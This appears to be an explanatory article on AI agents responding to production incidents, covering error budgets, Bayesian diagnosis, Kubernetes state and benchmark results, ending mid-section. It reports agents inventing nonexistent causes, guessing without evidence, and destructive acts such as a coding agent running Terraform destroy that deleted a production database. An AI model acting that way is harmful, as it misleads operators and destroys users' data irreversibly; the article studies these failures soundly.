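# AI agents in site reliability engineering: acting on live production systems

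## Incident response and the agents that attempt it

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the work of keeping online services running in production, the live system that users depend on, as opposed to the copies that developers use for testing. An incident is an unexpected failure or slowdown of a service in production, and the engineer on call has to find out what is wrong and get the service working again. Companies have begun to give part of that job to AI agents, which are language models that call tools in a loop. An agent runs a query, receives the result, and then runs another query or a command that changes the system. Amazon, Microsoft and several smaller firms already sell such agents, as Clark, Su and colleagues note in *SREGym* (2026), which presents a test environment for them.

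Site reliability engineering began at Google, where in 2003 Ben Treynor Sloss, who had until then worked only in software engineering, took over a team of seven that ran production. In the *Introduction* to Google's book on the subject, he later described the result as "what happens when you ask a software engineer to design an operations team". Before then, companies usually had developers write the software and system administrators run it by hand. They needed more administrators as traffic grew, and the two groups were in conflict because developers wanted to release new features and administrators wanted nothing to change while they were on call. Google had engineers run the service instead, and capped their operational work (tickets, on-call duty, manual tasks) at half their time so that they could spend the rest writing software to eliminate the manual work.

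Site reliability engineers have long wanted to automate repairs. Earlier automation mostly followed rules that an engineer had written in advance. An agent works out its response during the incident, so it might handle a failure that nobody foresaw, but its next action is also harder to predict.

### How reliable a service has to be

Engineers set a reliability target that allows for some failures. A user reaches the service through a laptop, a home network and an internet provider that together fail far more often than a good service does, so eliminating the last fraction of a percent of failures would cost a great deal and users would not notice. Google's *Service Level Objectives* defines a service level indicator as a measurement of how well the service is doing, and a service level objective as the value that the indicator should reach. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends using the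 ratio of good events to all events as the indicator, such as successful requests divided by total requests.

The error budget is one minus the objective. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a service with a 99.9% availability objective may be down for 0.1% of them, or about 43 minutes. The budget can also be counted in requests. If a service receives 3 million requests in four weeks, a 99.9% objective allows 3,000 of them to fail, and an outage that causes 1,500 failures uses half the budget.

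At 99.99% the monthly allowance shrinks to a little over four minutes, and a person who has to wake up, open a laptop and read an alert may use all of it before doing anything. Much of the appeal of agents lies here. Availability depends on the mean time between the start of service and a failure (MTTF) and the mean time to repair (MTTR):

availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

Halving the repair time increases availability as much as doubling the time to failure, and a faster responder can shorten the repair time.

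Teams use their error budget mainly on releases, because new software is risky. Google attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system, but it has published no data to support that figure, which comes from the first edition of a book it has since rewritten. If the figure is even roughly right, automated repairs belong to the class of events that causes most outages, because a repair is also a change to a live system.

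### What the system looks like

A large online service usually consists of many small services, each with one job, such as checking a password or fetching a photograph. A single page view may pass through a dozen of them. Databases store the records, and queues hold messages until a service is ready to process them. All of this runs on a group of machines called a cluster, and developers release new versions of individual parts all the time. Malesevic and Heiser write in *AI in SRE* that AI tools now let developers produce far more code, which creates more chances to introduce defects.

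Such a system commonly runs on software called Kubernetes. Engineers write a description of which programs should run, how many copies of each, and with which settings. Kubernetes starts the copies, restarts those that crash, and places new ones elsewhere when a machine fails. The smallest unit it starts and stops is called a pod. Because Kubernetes keeps restoring the system to match the description, a responder who deletes a broken pod will usually get an identical one with the same fault, and the lasting repair is to correct the description.

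In one scenario that Clark and colleagues built, the service that handles user identities in a model social network has the wrong network port number. Other services cannot reach it, so users' requests fail. The wrong number is the fault, meaning the underlying defect, while the failure is what users notice. The scenario also has a second fault, a bad scheduling setting that keeps a monitoring component from starting. Users do not notice this one, but an engineer looking at the cluster will find both.

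### The steps of an incident

Incident response starts with detection, usually by a monitoring program that alerts the engineer on call when an indicator moves outside its limits. *Incident Management Guide*, by Crume, Cepoi and colleagues, advises teams to set alerts on symptoms that users experience rather than on the system's internal behaviour, since internal oddities often do no harm. The engineer then triages the problem, judging how bad it is and what deserves attention first. In the social network, that would be the port number. For a large incident, Google splits the work among an incident commander, who coordinates; a communications lead, who keeps everyone else informed; and an operations lead, who works on the system itself.

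Diagnosis means identifying the fault and how it produces the symptoms. Engineers work from telemetry, the data that a system emits about itself. Metrics are numbers over time, such as errors per second; logs are written records of single events; traces follow one request from service to service. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* presents diagnosis as a cycle of guessing a cause and testing the guess, by comparing it with the telemetry or by making a controlled change and watching the result. It helps to ask early what changed last, since the 70% figure suggests that a recent change is often the cause.

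Mitigation is any action that restores service, whether or not it removes the fault. The next step is verification, which means checking that users' requests succeed again and keep succeeding. Afterwards the team holds a review and writes a postmortem, an account of what happened and what should change. By custom, the postmortem blames no individual.

In practice, responders often mitigate before they have a diagnosis, which is the standard advice. Mace (2020) argues in *Generic mitigations* that users suffer until somebody stops the damage, while finding the fault takes an unpredictable time that is very hard to shorten, because teams would mostly have caught easily found faults before release. A team therefore does better to prepare a few actions that help against many kinds of failure and require little understanding of the current one. The most common is a rollback, which returns the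 software to an earlier version. Others are draining traffic away from a broken site, degrading the service so that it does less work but stays up, adding capacity, and quarantining the one user or database row that is causing the problem. Once service is restored, the team can look for the fault later.

The advice to restore service first has limits, and Mace names one. Suppose a bad release reaches one site, the responder drains that site, and half an hour later the same release reaches the next. The drain only delayed the problem, because the responder did not know what kind of failure it was. Some diagnosis therefore has to come first, though much less than a full one. Google gives a different exception. Where a bug may be corrupting data beyond recovery, freezing the system can be better than keeping it up, because losing the data can be worse than downtime.

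### What an agent receives

An on-call agent works with the same kinds of tools as an engineer. In the environment of Clark and colleagues, it can query metrics, search logs, inspect traces and run kubectl, the command-line program for inspecting and controlling Kubernetes. It submits a diagnosis in plain language and later signals that it has finished its mitigation. It has 1,800 seconds, or half an hour, for the whole task. A total outage of that length would use about 70% of the downtime that a 99.9% availability target allows in a month.

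Agents mostly use these tools to inspect the system. Of the tool calls that Clark and colleagues recorded, between 60% and 72% were read-only kubectl commands, and agents typically ran about 19 to 28 of these before first changing anything. Other test environments have a similar design, including *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), which runs real applications on short-lived clusters under sustained load.

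In production, an agent's permissions matter more than its tools. The same tool, kubectl, can list pods or delete a database, so an operator has to decide which commands the agent's account may run. Permissions vary widely in practice. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes one Google agent that has read-only access and about two minutes to add context to an alert before a person opens it.

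According to Google, engineers who are new to a system usually struggle because they know too little about how it should behave, rather than because they lack troubleshooting skill. An agent given only tools and permissions has the same problem at every incident. Operators can help by giving it maps of service dependencies, records of past incidents, and playbooks, which are the written instructions a team prepares for its alerts. Google credits playbooks with a roughly threefold improvement in human engineers' repair time over improvisation.

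### The incident as a decision process

The partially observable Markov decision process is decision theory's standard model for acting repeatedly on a system that the decision-maker cannot fully see. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and "partially observable" means that the decision-maker receives readings from the system but never the state itself. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) applies the model to recovery from cyberattacks. The hidden state is how far recovery has progressed, logs and alerts give partial evidence of it, and the aim is to minimize total recovery time. Ordinary incidents have no attacker but fit the same model.

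| Component | Symbol | In an incident |
|---|---|---|
| States | s | Everything true of the system at one moment: software versions, settings, stored data, queue contents, health of the hardware |
| Actions | a | Queries, tests, restarts, rollbacks, changes of settings, waiting |
| Transition rule | T(s, a, s′) | The probability that action a takes the system from state s to state s′ |
| Observations | o | Metrics, logs, traces, the output of commands |
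| Observation rule | O(s′, a, o) | The probability of reading o when action a has led to state s′ |
| Cost | c(s, a) | Failed requests, minutes of downtime, lost data |

The aim is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that keeps the expected total cost as low as possible. Since the state is hidden, an ideal decision-maker keeps a belief b(s), a probability for every state, and revises it after each action and reading:

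b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The sum predicts the system's state after the action. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states in which the reading would be likely, and ∝ means that the results are then scaled to add up to one. No language model carries out this calculation over a real cluster, which has far too many states to list. The formula describes how an ideal agent would use good evidence.

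In a case from Google, an application cannot reach its database, either because the network between them has failed or because the database is refusing connections. Suppose the two are equally likely, and a ping, a small test message, gets an answer 95% of the time if the network is sound and 5% of the time if it is broken. The ping does not change the system, so only the observation rule matters. An answer raises the probability that the database is at fault from 50% to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.025) = 95%. But if a firewall blocks messages from the engineer's workstation, the ping fails in either case and the probability stays at 50%. An engineer who did not know about the firewall would blame the network with some confidence and be wrong half the time.

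Four features of production make this decision problem hard for an agent, and each is a property of one of the model's components.

The agent sees only part of the system, so some states that call for different actions look the same to it. The blocked ping is a small example. More telemetry helps only if it would differ between the states the agent needs to tell apart.

The effect of an action depends on everything the system has accumulated. Restarting a service is routine when its queue is empty, but if a million messages are waiting, the restart may overload the service as soon as it comes back up. The model can account for this only if the state s includes the queue, the half-finished writes and every stored record, which creates too many possible states to list.

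An action is irreversible if no further steps can restore the previous state without unacceptable effort or harm. Deleting the only copy of a table is a clear example. A working backup makes the deletion reversible, but Mace regards backups as useless if nobody has practised restoring them.

No test fully reproduces production, because the real system's transition rule is unknown and nobody can rebuild it offline. A test cluster has less data, gentler traffic and a shorter history, and it follows its own transition rule, so a policy that works well there has only been tested on a different system. Google observes that real systems often have to be in a specific state before a failure occurs, and that deliberately putting a live system into that state may be too complex or require too much downtime.

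Many tests that could clarify an ambiguous reading also change the state of the system. In an example from Google, an engineer investigating a slow service turns on more detailed logging. The extra logging can slow the service further, and the engineer can no longer tell whether the original problem is getting worse or the logging is causing the added delay.

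## Diagnosing a fault from incomplete evidence

Telemetry usually rules out some faults and leaves several others possible, even when there is a great deal of it.

### Why telemetry leaves several explanations open

Some faults never show up in the telemetry, because a program emits only the logs and metrics that its developers wrote into it. In a few of the problems that Clark and colleagues built, a cap on memory or processor time helps cause the failure but produces no errors or failed traces. A responder can find the cap only by reading the deployment settings. Missing logs can also be a clue, since a crashed component stops writing them. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave recorded incidents to eleven language models and found that agents sometimes ignored a missing pod or an empty log.

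Telemetry also arrives late. Monitoring programs collect metrics at intervals and often average them over several minutes. Half a minute into a total outage, a five-minute average of the error rate has risen only to 10%, which is also what a small, steady fault would produce.

Traces may also be missing, because they take up a lot of storage and teams often keep only a sample. If a team keeps 1% of traces at random and a fault breaks 100 requests, the chance that it kept no traces of the broken requests is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

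Symptoms can appear far from their source. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, users of a train-booking application cannot pay. The payment service depends on the order service, whose logs show that a database is in read-only mode and rejecting new records. Given only that payments fail, the agent has to look up what the payment service depends on and then request the right logs. On this application, agents often blamed the service that reported an error instead of the shared database behind it. The model Qwen3.5-Plus identified the right kind of fault in 79% of cases but the right component in only 67%.

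*Gray Failure* (2017), by Huang, Guo and colleagues, describes faults in which monitors report a healthy system while users get errors. This can happen because monitors and users use different parts of the system. For example, a health check that fetches a tiny status page will nearly always succeed over a network link that loses one packet in fifty, but a user downloading a large photograph over the same link may give up.

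The hardest train-booking cases come close to this. They involve overloaded processors, network delays or lost packets, and every pod and service can look healthy. GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 88% of the easy faults in that application and 89% of the medium ones, but none of the hard ones. The best model diagnosed 29% of the hard faults. The test may be partly responsible for these low scores, because Wang and colleagues created the slowdowns with a fault-injection tool, which left no defect in the system for an agent to find.

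Agents also produce misleading readings themselves. Some tested a connection on the wrong port and mistook the refusal for a symptom of the incident.

### Weighing the evidence

Suppose that a service has started to fail. Judging by past incidents, its team gives a probability of 0.6 to a bad release, 0.3 to a failing dependency (another service that this one needs) and 0.1 to a disk fault. The responder then finds read errors in the logs. Such errors accompany 5% of bad releases, 10% of dependency failures and 90% of disk faults. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each cause:

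P(cause | read errors) = P(read errors | cause) × P(cause) / P(read errors)

| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of read errors | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad release | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Failing dependency | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Disk fault | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.6 |

The products add up to 0.15, which is P(read errors), and dividing each product by it gives the last column. The disk fault went from the least likely cause to the most likely. A team that rolls back the release out of habit is acting on a cause that now has a probability of one in five.

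The answer is only as accurate as the likelihoods, which few teams have measured. If half of dependency failures produced read errors, instead of a tenth, the dependency would be the most likely cause at 56%, and the disk would be at 33%.

The responder can try a repair now or gather more evidence first. Suppose each cause needs a different repair, which fixes only that cause, and each attempt takes ten minutes to carry out and check. The responder could first spend two minutes reading the disk's error records, which show errors for 95% of faulty disks and 5% of healthy ones. If the records show errors, the probability of a disk fault rises to 97%. If they don't, it falls to 7%, and the responder should start with one of the other repairs.

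| What the responder does | Expected outage from this point |
|---|---|
| Rolls back first, then repairs the disk, then the dependency | 0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 20 minutes |
| Repairs the disk first, then tries the other two | 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 16 minutes |
| Checks the disk's records, then follows the result | 2 + 12.8 = 14.8 minutes |
| Knows the cause for certain | 10 minutes |

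Rolling back first by habit adds four minutes. Checking the records takes two minutes but shortens the expected repair by 3.2 minutes, from 16 to 12.8. If the check took four minutes, it would lengthen the outage.

The time the check saves is proportional to the length of a repair attempt. It would save almost ten minutes if each attempt took half an hour, but only about 19 seconds if each took a minute, in which case the responder should just try the repairs. A read-only check's only drawback is the delay, which can sometimes be avoided by having a second responder run the check while the first attempts a repair.

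### How well agents diagnose faults in a live system

Clark and colleagues measured how agents handle this kind of uncertainty. Their environment runs demonstration applications, including a social network, a hotel-booking site and a train-ticket service, while simulated users send requests. Each of its 90 problems introduces one or more faults. Many of the faults are wrong settings. Others are code bugs, overloads, or failing system calls and unreadable disk sectors that imitate defective hardware. The largest application has 40 services, while a large company may run thousands.

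In half of the runs, the environment also generated noise unrelated to the fault. It restarted unrelated pods, delayed or dropped network traffic, or put extra load on a machine. Every five minutes it started two of these disturbances at random, and each lasted two minutes.

The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 grades the agent's written diagnosis against a description of the true fault. It answers nine yes-or-no questions, three each on where the fault began, what kind of fault it is (including details such as the wrong port number), and how far its effects reach. The pass mark is seven, so a diagnosis that gets one topic entirely wrong fails. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, its verdict matched a human expert's on 95. Sonnet 4.6 also powers two of the tested agents, which could bias the grades in their favour, but GPT-5.4 graded the same sample and reached the same verdict on 88.

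The tests covered two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and Stratus, a specialised SRE agent that was run with two different models. Each attempted every problem three times with noise and three times without, for 270 runs per condition. The table lists the success rate without noise first, then the rate with noise.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful mitigation | Both in the same run |
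|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% → 62.6% | 75.6% → 76.3% | 60.7% → 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% → 59.3% | 63.7% → 61.9% | 53.3% → 45.9% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% → 51.5% | 78.5% → 61.1% | 54.8% → 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% → 38.1% | 40.4% → 41.9% | 27.4% → 26.7% |

Noise lowered the diagnosis rate of every agent. Claude Code made 27 fewer correct diagnoses in 270 runs, a drop probably too large to be chance. Noise affected mitigation less, except for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, whose mitigation rate fell 17 points. That agent can undo a failed repair and try another. After a wrong diagnosis, it made an average of 3.8 attempts without noise but only 1.6 with it. It often ran out of time in the noisy runs, so the noise seems to have used up time it would otherwise have spent on retries.

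Without noise, Claude Code took an average of 293 seconds to submit a diagnosis, and Codex took 176. Speed matters because, in a total outage, Claude Code's diagnosis time alone would exceed the downtime that a 99.99% availability objective allows in a month.

Some agents scored higher with noise on a subset of 13 problems. These problems involve kinds of failure that earlier test sets lack, including disk faults and failures with several interacting causes, and the agents did much worse on them overall. Without noise, Claude Code correctly diagnosed 38.5% of them, compared with 81.4% of the new problems that resemble older tests. With noise, its rate on the 13 rose to 51.3%, and Codex and Stratus with Kimi K2.5 improved slightly. The noise is unlikely to have helped them, because the gains are small. Out of 39 runs each, Claude Code diagnosed five more correctly and the other two diagnosed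 one more each.

### Settling on the first anomaly

The agents often stopped at the first thing that looked wrong, but a busy system always contains a few oddities, and noise adds more. In one problem, the front end of an online shop lacked a setting it needed to send requests. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the front end in any run. Stratus found another component with a low memory limit and named that as the cause, while Claude Code blamed the software that collects traces. Neither checked whether the oddity it had found could explain what users were seeing.

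In another problem, the agents saw the decisive evidence and still kept their first idea. A service crashes because a wrong database password prevents it from logging in. Agents often attributed the crash to a lack of memory, even though they had seen a basic network connection to the database succeed while the application's own connection failed. That pattern fits a rejected login much better than a memory shortage. In one run, the agent mentioned the password setting several times as a possible cause but still settled on memory.

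No agent diagnosed the disk fault, in which a disk intermittently fails to return data and the databases on that machine crash with an input/output error. Stratus, Claude Code and Codex each tried the problem three times without noise, and no diagnosis scored above 0.22, equivalent to answering two of the nine questions correctly. All nine runs scored zero for identifying the kind of fault. The agents blamed dropped connections, excessive traffic, or an application that did not handle errors gracefully. None suggested checking the disk's health or the operating system's error messages, which a human engineer would usually do next.

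The worked example gave disk faults a prior of 0.1, and one log line was enough to make them the most likely cause. No evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis with a prior of zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior. The agents behaved as if defective hardware were not among the causes they considered. An operator could add it, for instance by requiring a hardware check whenever the logs contain read errors, but this helps only with faults that somebody thought of in advance.

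### Correct answers without the evidence

A grader that sees only the final answer cannot separate a diagnosis from a good guess, so Wang and colleagues scored the investigation as well. They produced 754 faults of 57 kinds in two applications, an online shop with 11 services and the train-booking application with 41, and recorded what a set of diagnostic tools returned. Agents then queried the recordings, so all of them faced the same incident. (Whether recordings can stand in for a live system is a question about testing.)

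For every case the researchers listed the facts that a complete diagnosis requires. In one case from the shop, Kubernetes should route currency conversions to pods with certain labels, but the pods lack one of those labels. The requirement is:

complete = no pods receive traffic AND (the configuration file OR (the required labels AND the pods' actual labels))

An agent may read both sets of labels in the configuration file or look up each set separately. If it reads only the required labels, it may well guess that the two sets do not match, but it has not confirmed the mismatch.

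GPT-5 named the right component and kind of fault in 68% of cases on both applications, but it gathered complete evidence in only about 40%. It was right despite incomplete evidence in 33.1% of the shop's cases and 29.4% of the train application's, nearly half of its correct answers. Wang and colleagues then read 100 such investigations by three models to check whether their list of required facts was too strict. In 73, the agent stopped at a revealing log message or event without tracing it to its source, and in 22 it guessed from evidence that also fitted other faults. Only five established the cause in a valid way that the researchers had not listed.

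Such guesses might be less successful in production. The agents received a list of the possible components and kinds of fault, which an on-call agent would not have. In one case, the response time of the shop's product catalogue rose from 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds, and the agent answered that the code contained an artificial delay. The answer was right, because a programmer had inserted a three-second pause, but the agent never opened the code. An overloaded processor or a slow network can also slow responses, and those problems need different repairs.

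The software around a model greatly affects how much evidence the model gathers. When Wang and colleagues ran the model GLM-5.1 in Codex instead of a simple loop of tool calls, the share of train-booking cases with complete evidence rose from 38% to 81%, and accuracy rose from 55% to 67%. The model also had to process about 60% more text.

Written procedures, the equivalent of playbooks, helped much less. When three models received procedures distilled from GPT-5's successful investigations, their average accuracy rose only from 70% to 71% on the shop and from 58% to 60% on the train application. Showing them three successful past investigations with similar symptoms raised accuracy to 79% on the shop but lowered it to 56% on the train application. Picking the right precedent before knowing the fault is hard because different faults can look alike.

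Longer investigations do not necessarily produce more accurate diagnoses. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) consists of 59 recorded Kubernetes incidents, and agents have to name every component responsible. An agent that misses one scores zero. An agent that finds them all scores the share of its named components that are correct, so if it names the only true cause and one false one, it scores 50%. When the benchmark launched in May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 46% with an average of 31 turns per incident, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 30% with 83. Models that investigated at length tended to add side effects of the fault, or the fault-injection software, to their answers.

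Newer models have improved modestly on this test. The best score at launch was 47%, from Claude Opus 4.7. In a later ranking, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. GPT-6 Astra used the fewest turns, 12.9 on average, but is not among the top three. All these models are newer than those Clark and colleagues tested, so the rates in the live environment may understate what current agents can do.

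Sometimes the evidence doesn't support any diagnosis, and an agent should be able to report that it has found nothing. ORCA-bench, by Gong and colleagues (2026), tests this by including 195 tasks with no fault among its 1,079 tasks on recorded telemetry. According to Fu and colleagues, the weakest model on ORCA-bench invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. This figure is weak evidence of how often the best models do the same.

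Stronger agents invent causes too. In one of Clark and colleagues' runs, traces showed a delay of about 300 milliseconds between a website's front end and its profile service, although the profile service answered within microseconds. The agent concluded that a rule in the network settings was adding 150 milliseconds in each direction and proposed removing it, but no such rule existed. The real cause was a setting, which the agent never looked at, that made programs clear unused memory far too often.

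### Whether mitigation needs a diagnosis

Much of this may not matter if Mace's argument for generic mitigations is right. A wrong diagnosis does little harm if a responder can restore service without knowing the fault. The live tests partly support him. After a wrong diagnosis, the agents that Clark and colleagues tested still mitigated the failure in 22% to 62% of runs, depending on the agent and the noise. A wrong diagnosis preceded about a fifth of Claude Code's successful mitigations without noise and nearly a third of those with noise. Restarts, which are a generic action, accounted for 29% to 40% of the changes Claude Code and Codex made.

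After a correct diagnosis, though, the success rate was 68% to 89%. Each agent's rate was 25 to 46 points lower after a wrong one. This gap probably overstates the benefit of a correct diagnosis, because some problems are harder both to diagnose and to repair. A "wrong" diagnosis may also be partly right. An agent that names the faulty component but gets the details wrong can fail the checklist and still know where to work. But in many of the successes that followed a wrong diagnosis, the agent saw that the failure persisted, formed a new hypothesis and eventually found the fault. Those runs show that an agent can succeed without a correct first diagnosis, which is a weaker claim than Mace's.

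The tests are also not quite a fair measure of Mace's advice. They count a mitigation as successful only if the agent has removed the fault and the system is healthy, so they would not give a team credit for following his advice and draining traffic from a broken site while the fault remains.

Decision theory gives a more exact answer than the success rates do. Information has value only if it could change the responder's choice. In the worked example, suppose the team can send all traffic to a second site that runs the previous release and has its own disks and its own copy of the dependency. Draining the first site then restores service whichever of the three causes is responsible, so the two-minute disk check has no value until service is restored. But if both sites run the new release, the drain fails in one case out of five, and knowing whether the release is to blame becomes useful.

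A correct diagnosis does not guarantee a correct repair. In R2Act (Qi et al., 2026), cited by Fu and colleagues, 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action. An operator who tests an agent only on diagnosis will miss these errors.

Trying one repair after another can also do harm that the worked example left out, since it assumed that a failed attempt takes ten minutes and leaves the system unchanged. In the live tests, an agent that had concluded that a low memory limit was the cause raised the limit, which left the fault in place and added an unnecessary change. A restart may also erase the evidence that would have identified the fault, so the second attempt can begin with less information than the first.

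## Repairing a system that keeps its state and keeps changing

A responder who runs the same command twice during an incident can get two different results, because the first run changed the system, users kept sending requests, and other people and programs made changes. A system's state is everything that persists in it and affects how it responds next. Developers try to confine state to a few components so that Kubernetes can replace a crashed copy of most services without losing anything, but nearly every request still depends on the components that hold state.

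### Where state sits

Besides its stored records, a database has unfinished transactions and locks, which stop two transactions from changing the same row at once. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *DiagDBench*, describe how trouble can spread through locks. When a table lacks an index, the structure that spares a database from reading the whole table, updates read more rows and hold their locks longer, and other transactions queue up behind them. The repair is to add the index, but in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the ordinary command for building an index blocks all changes to the table until it finishes. That takes only a moment on a small table, but on a large, busy one it can stop a service that was previously just slow.

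Queues delay the effect of a repair. If a million messages have piled up, 500 more arrive each second and the repaired service processes 800 a second, the backlog shrinks by 300 a second and takes nearly an hour to clear. An agent that checks the queue after five minutes will find 910,000 messages still waiting and might undo a repair that is working.

A cache keeps copies of recently used data in fast memory so that most requests never reach the database. At midday, a shop's pages might need 1,000 lookups a second, of which the cache answers 95% and the database handles the other 50. If an engineer suspects that the cache contains outdated entries and empties it, all 1,000 lookups a second immediately go to the database, which can handle only 300. At night, when the shop needs only 200 lookups a second, the same command would be safe.

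Even an open database connection has state. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small open-weight models database tasks that contained hazards. One of the databases, Valkey, stores data in numbered sections and has a command that empties whichever section the connection has selected. Every new connection starts in section 0, where the researchers had put the production data. Agents permanently lost protected data in 57 Valkey trials, and in 23 of those they had meant to empty the test copy. A different layout would have prevented these losses, so the number is weak evidence of how often agents would make the mistake elsewhere.

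A configuration change can take effect weeks after someone makes it, because many programs read their settings only when they start. A restart meant to clear an unrelated problem then also applies a setting that somebody edited last month and never tested.

### Other actors and old readings

Many teams use a repository to store the description that Kubernetes enforces, and a controller updates the cluster from that repository every few minutes. If an agent corrects a wrong port number directly in the cluster, the service recovers, and the agent may close the incident before the controller puts the wrong number back. For the fix to last, the agent has to correct the number in the repository.

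An autoscaler adds and removes copies of a service as the load changes. Kubernetes' own autoscaler applies this rule and rounds up:

desired copies = current copies × (current load per copy / target load per copy)

If four copies of a service are running at 90% of their processor allowance and the target is 60%, the autoscaler increases the number to six. If an agent sets it to 12 instead, the load per copy falls to 30%, and after a few minutes the autoscaler reduces the number to six. Autoscaling can also leave a service with too few copies to handle the traffic that returns after a repair. When a fault makes requests fail immediately, the copies have little work to do, so the autoscaler removes some of them.

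Release pipelines also keep deploying new versions unless somebody halts them, and other responders may be working on the same problem. Here version 12 of a service is faulty and version 11 was sound:

| Time | Event | Version running afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent reads that version 12 is running and that a third of requests fail | 12 |
| 10:00:30 | An engineer rolls the service back | 11 |
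| 10:01:00 | The agent runs the command that returns a service to its previous version | 12 |

By default, Kubernetes' rollback command undoes the latest change to the service, which by 10:01 was the engineer's repair. The agent's decision was right for the system a minute earlier, but it brought the fault back. The engineer saw the errors stop and then return, and may now wrongly conclude that version 11 is faulty too.

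The agent could have avoided this by naming the version it wanted, since an instruction to run version 11 has the same result however many people give it. Kubernetes can also catch some outdated decisions. It gives every object a version number that rises with each change. If an update includes the number the sender last read and the object has changed since, Kubernetes rejects the update and the sender has to read the object again. This check covers only the object itself, so an agent that removes spare copies because traffic is low gets no warning if traffic has since doubled.

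The older a reading is, the more likely it is to be out of date. If others change the relevant part of a system at random moments, once every ten minutes on average, the probability of at least one change within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/10). That is about 10% for a reading one minute old and 39% for one five minutes old. Claude Code took nearly five minutes on average to reach a diagnosis, so at this rate of change its earliest readings would often be out of date before it began a repair.

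An agent can also do damage by acting on an outdated record of the system. Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources, relies on a file that lists what it manages. Kaya and colleagues recount that in February 2026, a coding agent working for the online community DataTalks.Club ran Terraform's destroy command with an outdated copy of this file. The command deleted the production database and its automated snapshots. The data was recovered a day later only because Amazon's support staff had their own snapshot.

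### Collapses that outlast their trigger

Sometimes a system's state alone keeps a service down. A metastable failure is a collapse that sustains itself after its trigger has passed. Bronson and colleagues defined the term in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), and Huang and colleagues then collected real cases in *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022). According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), Huang's team found 22 such failures at 11 organisations, and at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service over a decade were metastable. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes these failures as rare overall but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages.

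Retries sustained more than half of the collected failures. A client that receives no answer within a time limit sends its request again. This helps when a single message gets lost, but when the server is overloaded, each retry adds to the load.

Consider a service with a demand D of 700 requests a second and a capacity C of 1,000, whose clients retry each failed request up to twice. If a fraction p of attempts fails, the offered load L, which counts every attempt that reaches the service, is

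L = D × (1 + p + p²)

Normally nothing fails, so L is 700 and the service has capacity to spare. Then a network fault holds requests back for a few seconds and releases them all at once. The service falls behind and every request times out, so p = 1 and the offered load rises to 3 × 700 = 2,100. This is more than twice the capacity, so requests keep timing out and clients keep retrying long after the network has recovered.

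| Action | Offered load while everything fails | Capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 2,100 | 1,000 | Collapse continues |
| Double the capacity | 2,100 | 2,000 | Collapse continues |
| Allow only one retry | 1,400 | 1,000 | Collapse continues |
| Turn retries off | 700 | 1,000 | Service recovers |
| Admit only 300 requests a second | 900 | 1,000 | Service recovers |

Cutting demand works if 3D is less than C, which here means fewer than about 333 requests a second. At any demand between 333 and 1,000, the service can be either healthy or collapsed, and it stays in that state until something pushes it into the other. An operator can therefore admit 300 requests a second, wait for the backlog to clear, and return to 700 without causing another collapse. This means turning away more than half of all requests for a while, which an agent whose only goal is to reduce errors is unlikely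 to do. Restarting the servers would not help, because no request succeeds during the restart and the retries continue.

The example makes several simplifying assumptions. Demand stays at 700 because users neither give up nor reload the page. Clients retry immediately, whereas well-designed ones wait longer after each failure. The service does as much work on a request that times out as on one that succeeds.

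The most important assumption is that an overloaded service answers nothing in time. This can happen if requests wait in one long queue, because the service then spends its capacity on requests whose senders have already given up. If it instead answered 1,000 attempts a second promptly and rejected the rest, 52% of attempts would fail at first. The offered load would drop to about 1,260 attempts a second in the next round and about 870 in the one after, which is below capacity, so the collapse would end without intervention. Engineers therefore build services that shed load, rejecting some requests immediately to answer the others.

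Collapses can also sustain themselves by reducing capacity. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) describes the usual classification, which has four classes because the trigger and the sustaining effect can each either add load or reduce capacity. Emptying the shop's cache could start a capacity-reducing loop. If the overloaded database responds too late for the cache to store the results, the cache stays empty and the database stays overloaded. Clark and colleagues include metastable failures among their test problems.

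### Choosing a valid repair

In the retry storm, a responder can correctly see that the service is overloaded and still choose the wrong repair, because adding capacity is the obvious response and doubling the capacity fails. Qi, Luan and colleagues measured how often language models make this kind of error (*Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, 2026). Their benchmark, R2Act, contains 302 recorded incidents from an online shop running on Kubernetes. The researchers injected faults into six of the shop's services. The eight kinds of fault included crashed pods, memory shortages and failures of DNS, which translates a service's name into a network address.

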